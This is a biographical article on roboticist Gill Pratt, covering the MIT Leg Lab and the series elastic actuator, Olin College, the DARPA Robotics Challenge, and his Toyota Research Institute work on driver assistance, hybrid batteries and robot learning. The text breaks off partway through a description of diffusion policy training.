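# Gill Pratt: his career from the MIT Leg Lab to the Toyota Research Institute

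## Who is Gill Pratt, and what did he do at MIT and Olin College?

Gill Pratt is an American roboticist who has led the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), Toyota's US research company for AI, robotics, driving and materials, since January 2016. He is also Chief Scientist and Executive Fellow for Research of Toyota Motor Corporation and an executive advisor to Toyota Central R&D Labs in Japan, according to Toyota's official biography, *Dr. Gill Pratt*. Before Toyota, he spent more than five years at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where he ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots.

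Earlier in his career, Pratt directed the Leg Lab, a laboratory for walking and running machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). There he and a graduate student, Matthew Williamson, invented the series elastic actuator, a robot-joint drive that contains a spring. He then joined the founding faculty of Olin College, an engineering school in Needham, Massachusetts.

| Date | Event |
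|---|---|
| 1983, 1987, 1990 | Bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees from MIT |
| 1995 | Marc Raibert leaves MIT, and Pratt takes over the Leg Lab (probably the same year); Pratt and Williamson publish the series elastic actuator |
| 2001 | Pratt still directs the Leg Lab, now with Hugh Herr |
| August 2002 | Olin College, with Pratt as a founding professor, takes in its first class |
| January 2010 to August 2015 | Program manager at DARPA |
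| September 2015 | Toyota announces his appointment; he starts as an executive technical advisor |
| January 2016 | Founding chief executive of TRI |

### Education and first jobs

Pratt earned all three of his degrees in electrical engineering and computer science. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Pulse computation* (1990), under the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin. Nerve cells signal to one another in brief pulses, or spikes, and Toyota currently describes the thesis as dealing with computation by spikes in both natural and artificial neural systems. An older DARPA profile describes the thesis as being in neurophysiology, but the difference is mainly in the label.

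Olin College's *Gill Pratt* also lists two jobs in industry, without dates. At Bell Labs in New Jersey, he worked in two research departments, one for physics and one for computer science. He was also Director of Network Development at Lisp Machine, Inc., which made computers built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research.

### The Leg Lab: from running to walking

Marc Raibert started the Leg Lab at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and moved it to MIT in 1986. His case for legs was partly practical. In *Legged Robots*, he estimated that wheeled and tracked vehicles can reach only about half of the earth's land, while animals on foot can reach much more.

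His machines could run before anyone had built one that walked well. They included a one-legged robot that bounced like a pogo stick, and two-legged and four-legged runners. MIT News' *Aerobatics, running* reported in February 1995 that one of the bipeds held the robot land speed record of 13 miles per hour. The machines needed surprisingly little control. The computer adjusted the length of the stride and the springiness of the leg instead of directing every joint at every instant, and the bouncing itself produced the rest of the motion.

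In *Legged robots at MIT*, Pratt (2000) explained why he did not just continue with running. Raibert's rules used the result of each step to calculate the effort for the next, but walking seemed to need smooth, continuous control of the joints, especially when the robot was speeding up, slowing down or recovering. Nobody knew how to combine that control with the leg's passive swing, so Pratt split the lab's work into two efforts, one on better electric actuators and robot design and the other on walking algorithms.

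Pratt probably took over from Raibert in 1995, but the date is not certain. MIT News still had Raibert in charge in February 1995, and *Marc Raibert*, a profile from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), ends his MIT professorship in that year. Pratt was director by May 1998, according to MIT News' *MIT robots described at Museum of Science* (1998). That article calls him an assistant professor, whereas the Toyota, Olin and DARPA biographies all say associate professor. A promotion after 1998 would explain the difference, but none of the biographies dates one.

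### The series elastic actuator

An actuator is the part of a robot that produces motion or force at a joint, usually an electric motor with gears. In the mid-1990s designers tried to make everything between the motor and the limb as stiff as possible so that they could control the limb's position accurately. If those parts bend under a load, the limb ends up at a different angle from the one the controller set. Flexible parts also vibrate, and a controller that reacts too quickly will make the vibration worse. Stiffer parts vibrate at higher frequencies, so the controller can react faster without losing stability.

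Pratt and Williamson's objection began with the gears. Electric motors produce little torque for their weight and deliver high power only at high speed, so a robot that moves slowly under load needs gears. Gears add friction, play between the teeth and uneven torque. A gearbox with a ratio of N to 1 also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt from the outside, by N². Pratt and Williamson's own test actuator had a ratio of 66 to 1, which multiplies the inertia by 4,356. When such a limb hits something, both the gear teeth and the object take the shock. Industrial robots could avoid gears by using large motors that drive the joint directly, but those were too heavy for a robot that has to carry itself.

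Their remedy was a spring, placed on purpose between the gears and the load. Pratt, Williamson and colleagues, in *Stiffness Isn't Everything*, set out what it gains:

- The spring spreads a sudden blow over time, which lowers the peak force on the gear teeth.
- The limb no longer presents the motor's full magnified inertia to a sudden impact, so accidental contact does less damage.
- Force control becomes more accurate. The force on the load is proportional to the spring's deflection, so the motor only has to set a position, and gears transmit position far more faithfully than force.
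- Force control becomes more stable. Force feedback works well at low frequencies, where it cancels the stiffness of the spring, and two masses cannot vibrate against a spring of zero stiffness.
- The spring can store energy and give it back, as tendons do in running animals.

Pratt and colleagues added that a designer can now choose gears with high friction and little play, and that such gears can be cheap.

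Peter Dilworth, who built robots in the lab, used the example of an arm meeting a wall to explain the difference between position control and force control in Scientific American's *Walking the Dinosaur*. An arm under position control, with a target slightly inside the wall, will push with enormous torque to get there. An arm under force control moves until it meets the wall and then rests against it with the commanded force. Engineers call a joint's resistance to movement its impedance, and a low-impedance joint yields when someone pushes it.

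#### What the spring costs

The spring limits how quickly the actuator can change its force. To change the force on a stationary load, the motor must first wind or unwind the spring, which gets harder the faster the force has to change. Williamson (1995), in his thesis *Series Elastic Actuators*, presents the design as trading bandwidth (how quickly the force can vary) for quiet, stable force control and protection against shock.

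The mathematics is short. Let $X_m$ and $X_l$ be the positions of the motor and the load, $K_s$ the stiffness of the spring and $M_m$ the inertia of the motor as felt through the gears. The force on the load is

$$F_l = K_s(X_m - X_l)$$

If everything moves back and forth at frequency $\omega$, the motor has to supply

$$F_m = F_l - \frac{M_m}{K_s}\omega^2 F_l - M_m\omega^2 X_l$$

The first term is the force that passes through the spring to the load. The second accelerates the motor to change the spring's deflection, and the third accelerates it to keep up with the load. A stiff actuator has the first and third terms too, but the spring adds the second. The minus signs appear because acceleration in a back-and-forth motion always points against the displacement. They also mean that the second term can sometimes cancel part of the force the motor would otherwise have to produce.

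The test actuator had a 25-watt motor, the 66-to-1 gearbox and a steel torsion spring with a stiffness of 34 newton-meters (Nm) per radian. The motor's inertia at the gearbox output was 0.02 kg m². Together these give a natural frequency of

$$\omega_n = \sqrt{K_s/M_m} = \sqrt{34/0.02} \approx 41 \text{ rad/s}$$

or about 7 cycles per second. A load of 1.57 Nm twists the spring by 1.57/34 = 0.046 radians, about 2.6 degrees. Strain gauges on the flat sides of the spring measured that twist, and so measured the force.

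When the load is held still, the third term is zero and the motor force is $(1 - \omega^2/\omega_n^2)$ times the load force. The motor must produce about 92% of the load force at 12 rad/s and more than four times as much at 94 rad/s, where almost all of its force goes into moving its own inertia against the spring.

#### The control loop

The controller has a feed-forward part and a feedback part. The feed-forward part calculates the three terms from the desired force and the measured motion of the load, then sends their sum to the motor. It deliberately undercompensates slightly on the third term, because aiming for full compensation could lead to overcompensation and make the joint unstable. The feedback part, an ordinary PID loop, compares the measured force with the desired one and corrects the remaining error based on its size, accumulated total and rate of change.

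Pratt and colleagues also derived a condition for safe contact. If the accumulated-error part of the control loop fades out early enough, the actuator is passive, meaning it cannot add net energy to a vibration, and it stays stable against any object that is also passive. In the test version, they left out the second feed-forward term, which is specific to the spring, and relied on feedback to compensate.

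#### The tests

For the tests, Pratt and Williamson attached the actuator's output shaft to a second, position-controlled motor, which swung the shaft back and forth in a sine wave. They commanded the actuator to produce a sine wave of force at the same frequency. By changing the size of the two waves and the delay between them, they could command it to imitate a spring, a damper, a mass or almost nothing. They measured the average error in force as a share of the force commanded.

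| Frequency | Force commanded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 rad/s | 1.57 Nm | Low, nearly constant error, with a small spike at 8.1 Nm/rad, the lowest impedance the rig could produce |
| 41 rad/s (resonance) | 1.57 Nm | Larger errors near zero impedance, small errors elsewhere |
| 94 rad/s | 0.37 Nm | Good only when the actuator imitated a spring or a damper; large errors near zero impedance |

At 94 rad/s they had to reduce the force because neither motor could manage large movements or torques that fast. The actuator did best there when it imitated a spring of about 40 Nm per radian, close to the 34 of the real one, which makes sense because the physical spring then takes up nearly all the movement and the motor hardly has to move. Near zero impedance, the motor must instead follow the freely swinging load without pushing on it. Following a swing of one radian takes about 2.9 Nm at 12 rad/s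 and about 177 Nm at 94 rad/s. The actuator's motor and the rig's second motor both hit their limits, so this test does not show how much the actuator alone could have done.

Pratt and colleagues repeated the exercise at 12, 25, 38 and 44 rad/s, this time measuring the largest force the actuator could produce within a fixed error. They found the same pattern. At 44 rad/s, just above resonance, the actuator already performed well only when it behaved like a spring.

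This would be a serious problem for a machine tool, but a walking robot takes only a step or two per second, well within the range where the actuator performed well. Most of the argument for the spring depends on that fact.

#### How soft should the spring be?

In *Series Elastic Actuator Development for a Biomimetic Walking Robot*, Robinson, Pratt and colleagues turned the idea into a design procedure. Producing large forces at high frequency requires a stiff spring, but low impedance and low friction require a soft one. If feedback raises the actuator's working frequency to three times the natural frequency of the motor and spring, the error from sticking friction falls to a ninth. The designer first picks the frequency at which the robot needs large forces, which determines the softest acceptable spring. The designer then checks that feedback can reduce friction and impedance enough.

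Their prototype weighed 1.13 kg, pushed with up to 1,350 newtons and could resolve forces as small as 2.5 newtons. Because of the transmission, its moving parts behaved like a mass of 128 kg. Without a spring, a robot's foot would have struck the floor with that effective mass.

Robinson and colleagues also credit earlier work by Russel Howard, whose 1990 MIT doctoral thesis proposed inferring force from a spring in series with the motor by comparing the positions of the motor and the output. The transmission lies between those two points and adds noise. Pratt and Williamson instead measured the spring itself. *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge* (Thielman, 2015), a newspaper profile, credits Pratt with the electric version but leaves out Williamson.

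### The robots that used it

Cog, an MIT humanoid, was the first robot to use the new actuators, which were in its arms. A two-legged walker called Spring Turkey followed, with springs in the cables that pulled its leg joints. Pratt and colleagues reported that in early trials both robots touched hard surfaces without becoming unstable and survived their knocks, most of which came from programming errors. Spring Turkey had taken only a few steps by then, and it was a planar robot, meaning it didn't have to balance sideways. Spring Flamingo, a later walker, used the same kind of drive.

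Joints that deliver a commanded force also allowed a different way to program walking called virtual model control, which Jerry Pratt developed as a student in the lab. The programmer imagines springs and dampers attached to the robot, for example one that holds the body up at a certain height and another that pulls it forward. The computer calculates the force each imaginary part would exert, then uses the geometry of the leg to convert those forces into joint torques for the actuators to produce. The robot moves roughly as if the parts were there. The method fails if friction in the gears absorbs the torque, so it depends on actuators that can deliver the commanded force.

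Troody was the lab's most popular machine. Dilworth modeled it on *Troodon*, a small dinosaur with a large brain for its size. It weighed about ten pounds, stood 18 inches high and had 16 joints and 36 sensors, according to MIT News' *MIT lab creates robotic dinosaur*, from 2001. Dilworth worked on it for four years before it walked. It then went from lifting one leg for half a second to walking around the desk in a week and a half. Troody could stumble over a notebook without falling, but it had no vision and made no decisions. Dilworth compared it to a radio-controlled car, steered with a joystick, and said that it might tip over if it stubbed a toe.

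The lab's other biped at the time, M2, resembled a pair of human legs and had to balance in all directions. The lab had achieved three-dimensional walking in simulation, but in 2001 the real M2 could stand and step in place but not walk forwards. Honda's P2 was already walking on its own, with position-controlled joints and only some rubbery material to absorb shocks. Robinson and colleagues called it the most remarkable of the other laboratories' walkers. Springs made contact gentler and force control practical, but they did not solve balance.

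Artificial limbs were another use. In 1998 Pratt described the lab's work on a robotic knee meant to let its wearer change walking speed and cross different terrain. Hugh Herr, his co-director in 2001, continued to work on artificial limbs at the MIT Media Lab, where designs for powered prostheses included series elastic actuators. One artificial knee adds a clutch in parallel with the motor and spring so that the leg can carry load without the motor working constantly.

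### Olin College

Pratt left MIT for Olin College, which had no students, no curriculum and at first no campus. According to Greis's *From The Ground Up* (2009), the F. W. Olin Foundation had spent six decades paying for 78 buildings at 58 colleges and universities. In 1997 it stopped funding buildings elsewhere and announced a college of its own, in response to calls for reform in engineering education. It eventually gave the project all its assets, about $460 million.

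The money let the founders start without inherited departments or courses, and it gave every student a merit scholarship toward tuition. Olin College's catalog describes a preliminary year in which 30 student "partners" designed the curriculum with the faculty. The first regular class arrived in August 2002 and graduated in May 2006.

Pratt was a founding professor of electrical and computer engineering at Olin and later Associate Dean of Faculty Affairs and Research, the post he held when he left for DARPA. His exact arrival date is unclear, but MIT News still placed him at the Leg Lab in 2001, so he probably moved between then and the college's opening.

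His research interests stayed close to those of the Leg Lab. DARPA's profile, written after his years at Olin, lists low-impedance actuators, control methods for mobility and manipulation, and neuroscience techniques for robot perception. It also lists better platforms for teaching robotics to college students, which fits Olin's focus on teaching. Olin College credits him with patents in robotics, intelligent prosthetics and orthotics, computer design, and power systems for electric vehicles, but does not specify which employer he was working for at the time of each.

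He has since returned to Olin as a trustee. In Olin College's *Gill Pratt, Toyota executive and Olin Founding Faculty, joins Board of Trustees*, he said he came back for the same reason he first joined, "to help young people discover the joy of learning" and the satisfaction of work that improves other people's lives.

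## What did he run at DARPA, and what did the Robotics Challenge show?

Pratt joined DARPA's Defense Sciences Office in January 2010, moving from building robots to funding and testing other people's. A DARPA program manager chooses a technical goal, pays outside teams to work toward it and measures their progress. Dharmendra Modha, who led one such team at IBM, wrote that the agency had provided "mission, money, mandate, meaning, motivation, and metrics." Managers stay for only a few years, so programs often pass from one manager to another. Pratt started the DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) and probably one research program, and he seems to have inherited two others.

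### Hands, legs and brain-like chips

Autonomous Robotic Manipulation (ARM) aimed to build robots that could grasp and use objects better on their own than under a person's remote control. Pratt appears to have inherited the program, since Robert Mandelbaum was speaking for it as a DARPA manager when Assembly Magazine covered its launch in April 2010. In tests in November 2011, the best team succeeded in 93% of its grasps, according to *Darpa's robotics simulator/test platform reaches 2nd milestone* (2012). The software had no model of some of the objects. Other teams designed hands with three or four fingers that would cost as little as $3,000 each in batches of 1,000. Existing hands cost $50,000, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *DARPA's Low Cost Hand Hardware* (2013).

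Maximum Mobility and Manipulation (M3) aimed to find better ways to design, build and control robots. Pratt probably started it. International Business Times' *DARPA's Robot Cheetah Breaks Speed Record* dates its start to March 2011, after he arrived. DARPA's *Maximum Mobility and Manipulation* also describes work on design tools, fabrication and control, which closely matches the interests in his DARPA profile. M3's best-known robot was Cheetah, built by Raibert's company Boston Dynamics. *Cheetah robot breaks its own land-speed record, and Bolt's* (2012) reported that it ran 20 meters at 28.3 miles per hour that year, slightly faster than Usain Bolt's peak of 27.78. However, Cheetah ran on a treadmill, drew power from an external pump and was kept centered by a boom. It used most of its power to swing and lift its legs, since it did not have to push itself forward.

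SyNAPSE, a program to build computer chips modeled on the brain, was closer to Pratt's doctoral thesis on computing with spikes. Todd Hylton created the program and still managed it in April 2011, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DARPA Developing Brain-Modeled Machines* (2011). Hylton was working at a robotics startup from 2012, so Pratt probably took over around then. Pratt was in charge by August 2014, when IBM's team described its TrueNorth chip in *Science*. The chip had a million electronic neurons and 256 million connections between them, and ran on less than 100 milliwatts. In pattern-recognition tests it used about a hundredth of the energy of conventional computers, according to DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014). It saved energy by spreading memory and computation across the chip, so that data traveled only short distances, and by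 computing only when there was data to process. Pratt explained that transistors had become so cheap that designers could use huge numbers of them sparingly and focus on saving energy.

### From Fukushima to a contest

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Radiation made it dangerous for people to go in, and the robots that responders sent instead achieved little. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) traces the contest to that failure. DARPA also had an encouraging precedent in its races for driverless vehicles. No team got farther than 7.3 miles along the 150-mile desert course in the first race, in 2004, but four teams finished the next year's race.

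DARPA launched the Robotics Challenge in 2012 with four tracks. It paid Track A teams to build both a robot and its software, and Track B teams to write software alone. Tracks C and D were unfunded, C for software and D for complete systems. The software teams first competed in simulation in June 2013, guiding a virtual robot through three tasks. The best of them then got to use a real robot, a Boston Dynamics humanoid called Atlas.

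Supplying Atlas let those teams concentrate on software, according to the official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), a journal article by Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, including Pratt. The article gives the number of Atlas teams at the finals as six but lists seven.

### The 2013 trials

Sixteen teams met at a speedway in Homestead, Florida, on December 20 and 21, 2013. They had half an hour for each of eight tasks, and their robots were on tethers that would catch them if they fell. SCHAFT, a Japanese company, scored 27 of 32 points. IHMC Robotics, from a Florida research institute, scored 20, Tartan Rescue of Carnegie Mellon University 18 and MIT 16. Four teams thus scored at least half the points, and Pratt had said at the start that he would be thrilled if even one did.

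SCHAFT did not compete in the finals. Google bought the company, which moved to the self-funded track and then withdrew to work on a commercial product. Team KAIST of South Korea, which won the finals, had scored only eight points in Florida.

After the trials, DARPA published three goals Pratt had set for the finals. He wanted robots that fell less often and survived falls, robots that operated without cables, and more "task-level autonomy." In teleoperation, a person tells the robot which motions to make and where to put its limbs. With task-level autonomy, also called supervised autonomy, the person gives a command such as "Open the door," and the robot itself finds the handle and works out the motions and forces.

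### The rules of the finals

The finals took place in Pomona, California, on June 5 and 6, 2015. Each robot had an hour to work through a single course:

- drive a utility vehicle, and get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve through a full circle
- cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
- do a surprise task, which was throwing a switch on the first day and moving a plug between sockets on the second
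- cross a field of debris or tilted concrete blocks
- climb four steps

Driving the vehicle and getting out of it counted separately, so there were eight tasks, worth one point each. Every team had two runs, one a day, and kept the better score. Ties went to the team that had earned its last point in less time. A team could pick up a fallen robot, but then had to wait at least ten minutes before continuing. This rule was more lenient than the plan DARPA had announced in June 2014, which required robots to get up by themselves.

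The operators could not see the course, and DARPA deliberately degraded their connection to the robot. For the driving, the door and the stairs, the robot could send data at about 300 megabits per second. During the four tasks that represented the inside of a building, it could send at that rate for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. A second, two-way link stayed open at 9,600 bits per second, enough for commands and status reports but not for video.

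Krotkov and colleagues give two reasons for the blackouts. Walls and reflections disrupt radio signals in real disasters, and blackouts are a rough test of autonomy because a robot that needs less guidance loses less time when the signal drops. DARPA also wanted the weaker teams to score something, so it made the blackouts shorter as the run went on and stopped them after about 45 minutes.

### Who did what: turning the valve

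In its chapter of the book by Spenko and colleagues, Team KAIST describes how it divided the work. Turning the valve was an "indoor" task, so the operator could not steer the arm just by watching video.

1. The robot sends a small, heavily compressed photograph over the slow link, which takes about four seconds. Meanwhile its laser scanner measures the surroundings.
2. The operator marks the area of the image that contains the valve and chooses the task and the method.
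3. Software locates the valve's rim and spokes in the laser measurements.
4. The robot moves to a position calculated in advance, and stands or kneels depending on the height of the valve.
5. The hand reaches out. A force sensor in the wrist registers contact, and the software checks whether the fingers are in place.
6. The robot turns the valve by its center, by a spoke or with one finger between the spokes. The wrist can rotate endlessly, so the hand never has to let go and take a new grip.
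7. If the motion fails, the robot can retry or request more information. The operator can interrupt at any point.

For the third step, the software picks three laser points at random, calculates the circle that passes through them and checks how many other points lie near that circle. If the circle has center $c$, radius $r$ and a unit vector $n$ at right angles to its plane, the distance $d$ from a point $p$ to the rim is given by

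$$d^2 = \left(n\cdot(p-c)\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{\|p-c\|^2-\left(n\cdot(p-c)\right)^2}-r\right)^2$$

The first term measures the point's distance from the plane of the wheel, and the second measures its distance from the rim within that plane. The software counts points within 20 millimeters as part of the rim, then looks for spokes at equal angles around the center.

KAIST had prepared image-recognition software that could have found the valve without the operator, but the team preferred to have a person do it because it wanted recognition that was certain to work.

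### The 2015 results

Twenty-three teams competed. The top seven were:

| Team | Robot | Points | Time (min:s) | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | DRC-HUBO+ | 8 | 44:28 | $2 million |
| IHMC Robotics | Running Man (Atlas) | 8 | 50:26 | $1 million |
| Tartan Rescue | CHIMP | 8 | 55:15 | $500,000 |
| NimbRo Rescue | Momaro | 7 | 34:00 | |
| RoboSimian | RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 | |
| MIT | Atlas | 7 | 50:25 | |
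| WPI-CMU | WARNER (Atlas) | 7 | 56:06 | |

Four teams scored no points. KAIST's robot could walk, but it could also kneel and roll on wheels, which made it faster and much harder to tip over. CHIMP moved mainly on tracks. The IHMC team's robot was the only one of the top three that relied on walking. That team included Jerry Pratt, who had developed virtual model control in the Leg Lab.

The robots ran untethered, as Pratt had wanted, but were less stable than he had asked for. Krotkov and colleagues counted 26 falls in the official runs, and only CHIMP got back up and continued without human help. In informal tests, a person of ordinary fitness could finish the course in about two minutes, roughly 20 times faster than the winner. Each team had only two runs, so chance also greatly affected the ranking.

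### The robots were slow and fell over

Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) called the machines "almost universally unimpressive." Clips of robots falling over became the most widely shared record of the event.

Before the trials, DARPA compared the robots to a one-year-old child who would stumble and fall, and expected them to be roughly as competent as a two-year-old by the finals. After the finals, Pratt said that robotics was still in a "young age," according to Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*. He also pointed to the spectators, who groaned in sympathy at the falls and cheered every point. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that he thought their reaction might be one of the contest's biggest lessons. The crowd's affection does not show whether a robot could have helped at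 Fukushima.

The competitors gave a more useful response in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, in which Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Each of the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. No robot held the stair railing, and Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any fell because it moved too fast. Small surprises also caused problems. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with, and another team's robot fell after a four-centimeter error in estimating the level of the ground.

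Atkeson and most of his co-authors belonged to WPI-CMU, whose Atlas completed both runs without a fall or a rescue. As they explain in *No Falls, No Resets* (2015), their software checked for signs of impending failure and stopped the robot so that the operator could intervene. Their success suggests that bipeds could have avoided many of the falls even with the technology of 2015. They still concluded that no robot in the contest could have coped with the real Fukushima site.

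### People did much of the work

Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* defended the robots' progress but warned that the runs involved a lot of teleoperation. Spenko and colleagues largely agree, writing that robots generally did only the simplest actions, such as reaching for a valve, without direct human control. The rules made teleoperation easier because the blackouts followed a predictable pattern, and teams could use any number of operators and practice nearly every task in advance.

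Pratt and his co-authors answer that no team could have developed full autonomy for so many different tasks in the time available. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected the robots to work alone, which was never the goal. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about teleoperation, because more task-level autonomy was one of Pratt's three aims. KAIST has the best defense against that complaint, because it finished the whole course before the blackouts were due to end.

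### Disaster relief from a military agency

A robot that can drive, open doors and use tools in a damaged building could also do so in a war. DARPA justified the contest by pointing out that the Defense Department's strategy includes humanitarian and disaster relief. This explains why a military agency would pay for rescue robots, but it doesn't limit how people use the technology later.

Pratt presented the DRC as a disaster-response project, but he was open about the military uses of his other programs. He said Cheetah would contribute to robots for "future Department of Defense missions" and the SyNAPSE chip could help unmanned aircraft distinguish threats more accurately. DARPA's *ARM* lists "multiple military purposes" among that program's aims. Military use was therefore a real possibility despite the contest's humanitarian purpose.

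### Did it push the field forward?

The challenge's aim in 2012 was to speed up the development of robots that could work under human supervision in dangerous places. Teams made clear progress in the 18 months between the two physical contests. KAIST went from a quarter of the points to all of them, even though its robot had no cables and a much worse connection in the second contest. The teams also shared much open-source software, and some built machines that could survive repeated falls. Jerry Pratt guessed that the contest would bring the decade of the humanoid robot forward by perhaps ten years, but nobody can know when it would have arrived otherwise. DARPA had never planned another round, so the teams had no equivalent of the 2005 desert race in which to show how quickly they could improve on their results.

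Pratt has since cautioned that the contest predates recent advances in AI. Toyota Research Institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, a summary of his 2026 interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, links humanoids' current progress to improvements in their AI "brains." The DRC is therefore a poor guide to what robots can do now. In 2015 even the winning team relied on a person rather than its software to find the valve in a photograph.

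## What has he done at Toyota since 2015?

Pratt joined Toyota in September 2015, within days of leaving DARPA, to direct a five-year, $50 million research program. According to Robohub's *Former DARPA Program Manager Gill Pratt to direct Toyota’s new $50M robotics* (2015), Toyota partnered with Daniela Rus's AI laboratory at MIT and Fei-Fei Li's at Stanford to develop "advanced driving support."

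Two months later Toyota announced TRI, with $1 billion for its first five years. Pratt took charge in January 2016. Automotive Testing Technology International lists its four original aims:

- make cars safer, and eventually build one that cannot cause a crash
- give people who cannot drive, such as some older and disabled people, access to cars
- turn technology for moving around outdoors into products for use indoors
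- speed up scientific discovery with AI

The third aim meant robots, especially ones that could help older people at home. Pratt suggested in MIT Technology Review (2016) that robots could become for Toyota what cars were when the company still made looms.

Pratt hired people he knew. According to Claims Journal, they included Eric Krotkov and Larry Jackel, both former DARPA managers; James Kuffner from Google; John Leonard and Russ Tedrake from MIT; and Brian Storey from Olin College. He expected to compete well for talent in Silicon Valley because Toyota makes physical products, which he thought could improve people's lives more than another phone app.

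### His posts and what they cover

Toyota later made Pratt a Fellow, which Toyota Research Institute describes as a new way for technical specialists to help manage the company. He had his present titles by June 2020, according to Toyota's *Gill A. Pratt* (2020).

As chief executive of TRI, he directs its research on active safety, automated driving and robotics. As chief scientist and as an advisor to Toyota Central R&D Labs, he guides research strategy for Toyota Motor Corporation and the wider Toyota group. According to Toyota's current biography of him, he still holds all three posts as of late 2026. Toyota does not describe any of them as giving him control over which cars it builds.

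### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota's executives used to insist that a driver should stay fully engaged. By January 2016 the company was also working toward driverless cars. TRI pursued both approaches, calling the first Guardian and the second Chauffeur.

With Chauffeur, the system drives all the time and the person is a passenger. With Guardian, the person drives and the system steps in only when necessary:

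1. The driver steers, brakes and accelerates as usual.
2. Sensors track the road, and software predicts where other vehicles and people will go.
3. The software checks the driver's course against those predictions. If the course looks safe, it does nothing.
4. If a crash looks likely, the system warns the driver or briefly brakes, steers or accelerates.
5. When the danger has passed, the driver has full control again.

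Pratt compared this to the driver's-education cars of his youth, in which the instructor had a second steering wheel and brake pedal. In 2019 he presented a smoother version, modeled on fighter jets. The pilot moves the stick, and a computer turns the movement into commands that keep the jet within safe limits. Guardian would likewise blend the driver's commands with its own instead of switching between the two.

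Both systems need similar sensors and predictions, but Guardian can be useful much earlier. Suppose that drivers would have $c$ crashes over some distance without help. If Guardian prevents a share $r$ of them and causes $f$ new ones through mistaken interventions, the number left is

$$c(1-r)+f$$

Guardian therefore reduces crashes whenever $f$ is smaller than $rc$. If it prevents 50 of 100 crashes and causes five, 55 remain. Software that could handle only half of all dangerous situations would be unsafe as a Chauffeur, because no person would be driving to handle the other half. The calculation assumes people drive as carefully as before, but they may not if they come to rely on the system.

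### What reached the road

Toyota does not appear to have sold a car with the complete Guardian system. In 2018 it planned to combine Guardian with Uber's self-driving system in Sienna minivans, so that one system would drive and the other would check it. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, before the service began.

Some Toyota production cars have features close to the Guardian idea. Proactive Driving Assist, for example, brakes gently before a curve or when the car gets too close to a pedestrian or another vehicle. It is unclear how much TRI contributed to it. Toyota also launched a hands-free highway system in Japan in 2021, but the driver must supervise it, so it is neither Guardian nor Chauffeur.

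Since 2018 a separate company, now called Woven by Toyota, has done much of the work of turning research into driving software. Kuffner left TRI to become its first chief executive.

Toyota has turned to partners for fully driverless cars. In October 2026, it announced that it would build electric bZ4X cars with Waymo's driving system at its Takaoka plant (Toyota, 2026). The companies will start testing a fleet in Japan in 2027 and plan to expand to the United Kingdom and other markets later. The cars are for Waymo's ride-hailing service and will operate at Level 4, which means they need no human driver within set areas or conditions. The companies are still only exploring what they might do for privately owned cars.

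Toyota also bought a minority stake in Tier IV, a Japanese company that develops Level 4 driving software (Vimal, 2026, *Toyota backs Tier IV in level 4 autonomous vehicle push*). Executive Vice President Hiroki Nakajima spoke for Toyota on the Waymo agreement, which gives Woven by Toyota a role but does not mention TRI. There is no sign that either deal was Pratt's decision.

### The argument over hybrid batteries

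Pratt's most disputed work as Chief Scientist is his argument that battery materials are scarce, and that carmakers can therefore cut more carbon by spreading them over many hybrids than by putting them into a few fully electric cars.

Toyota expresses this as a ratio of 1:6:90. The materials in one long-range electric car could make six plug-in hybrids or 90 ordinary hybrids. Toyota also calculated that those 90 hybrids would save 37 times as much carbon over their lifetimes as the one electric car. By these figures, each hybrid saves

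$$37/90 \approx 0.41$$

or about 41% as much as an electric car. The hybrid is worse for the climate car for car, but far better per kilogram of battery.

The argument depends on how scarce the materials are. If 90 people would otherwise buy gasoline cars and there are materials for only one electric car, building it saves one unit of carbon, while using the materials for hybrids saves 37. If there are materials for 90 electric cars, electric cars save 90 units and hybrids still save 37. The two options save the same amount when there are enough materials for 37 electric cars.

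Critics answer that the supply is not fixed, because high prices encourage new mines and different battery chemistries. Lithium prices fell by more than 80% between late 2022 and 2024. A hybrid sold today will burn gasoline for its whole life, while an electric car gets cleaner as the power grid does. Pratt replies that a new mine can take more than a decade to open, compared with a few years for a battery factory.

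Toyota's expected hybrid sales weaken the case for a strict choice between hybrids and electric cars. Just Auto reports that Toyota expects to sell more than five million hybrids in fiscal 2026. If the battery materials for one long-range electric car are enough for 90 hybrids, five million hybrids use only as much as about 56,000 long-range electric cars. Carmakers worldwide sold more than ten million electric cars in 2024. Pratt is right that a hybrid is a good use of a small battery, especially for someone who would otherwise buy a gasoline car. But hybrids need so little material that making them gives Toyota hardly any reason to make fewer electric cars.

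### Teaching robots by demonstration

In TRI's best-known robotics work, robots learn tasks from examples, so engineers don't have to program each task in advance as teams did for the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

Researchers at Columbia University, TRI and MIT published the main method, diffusion policy, in 2023. Cheng Chi, then a doctoral student at Columbia, was the first author. In robotics, a "policy" is a rule for choosing a robot's next action based on what it senses.

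A person first performs the task several dozen times or more by teleoperation. The computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the person's commands. Training then works as follows:

1. The software picks a moment from a recording. It takes the observation at that moment, $O$, and the short sequence of actions that came next, $A$.
2. It adds random noise, $\varepsilon$, to the actions. The noise level, $k$, ranges from slight to so strong that the original actions disappear.
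3. A neural network receives the observation, the noisy actions and the noise level, and estimates what noise the software added.
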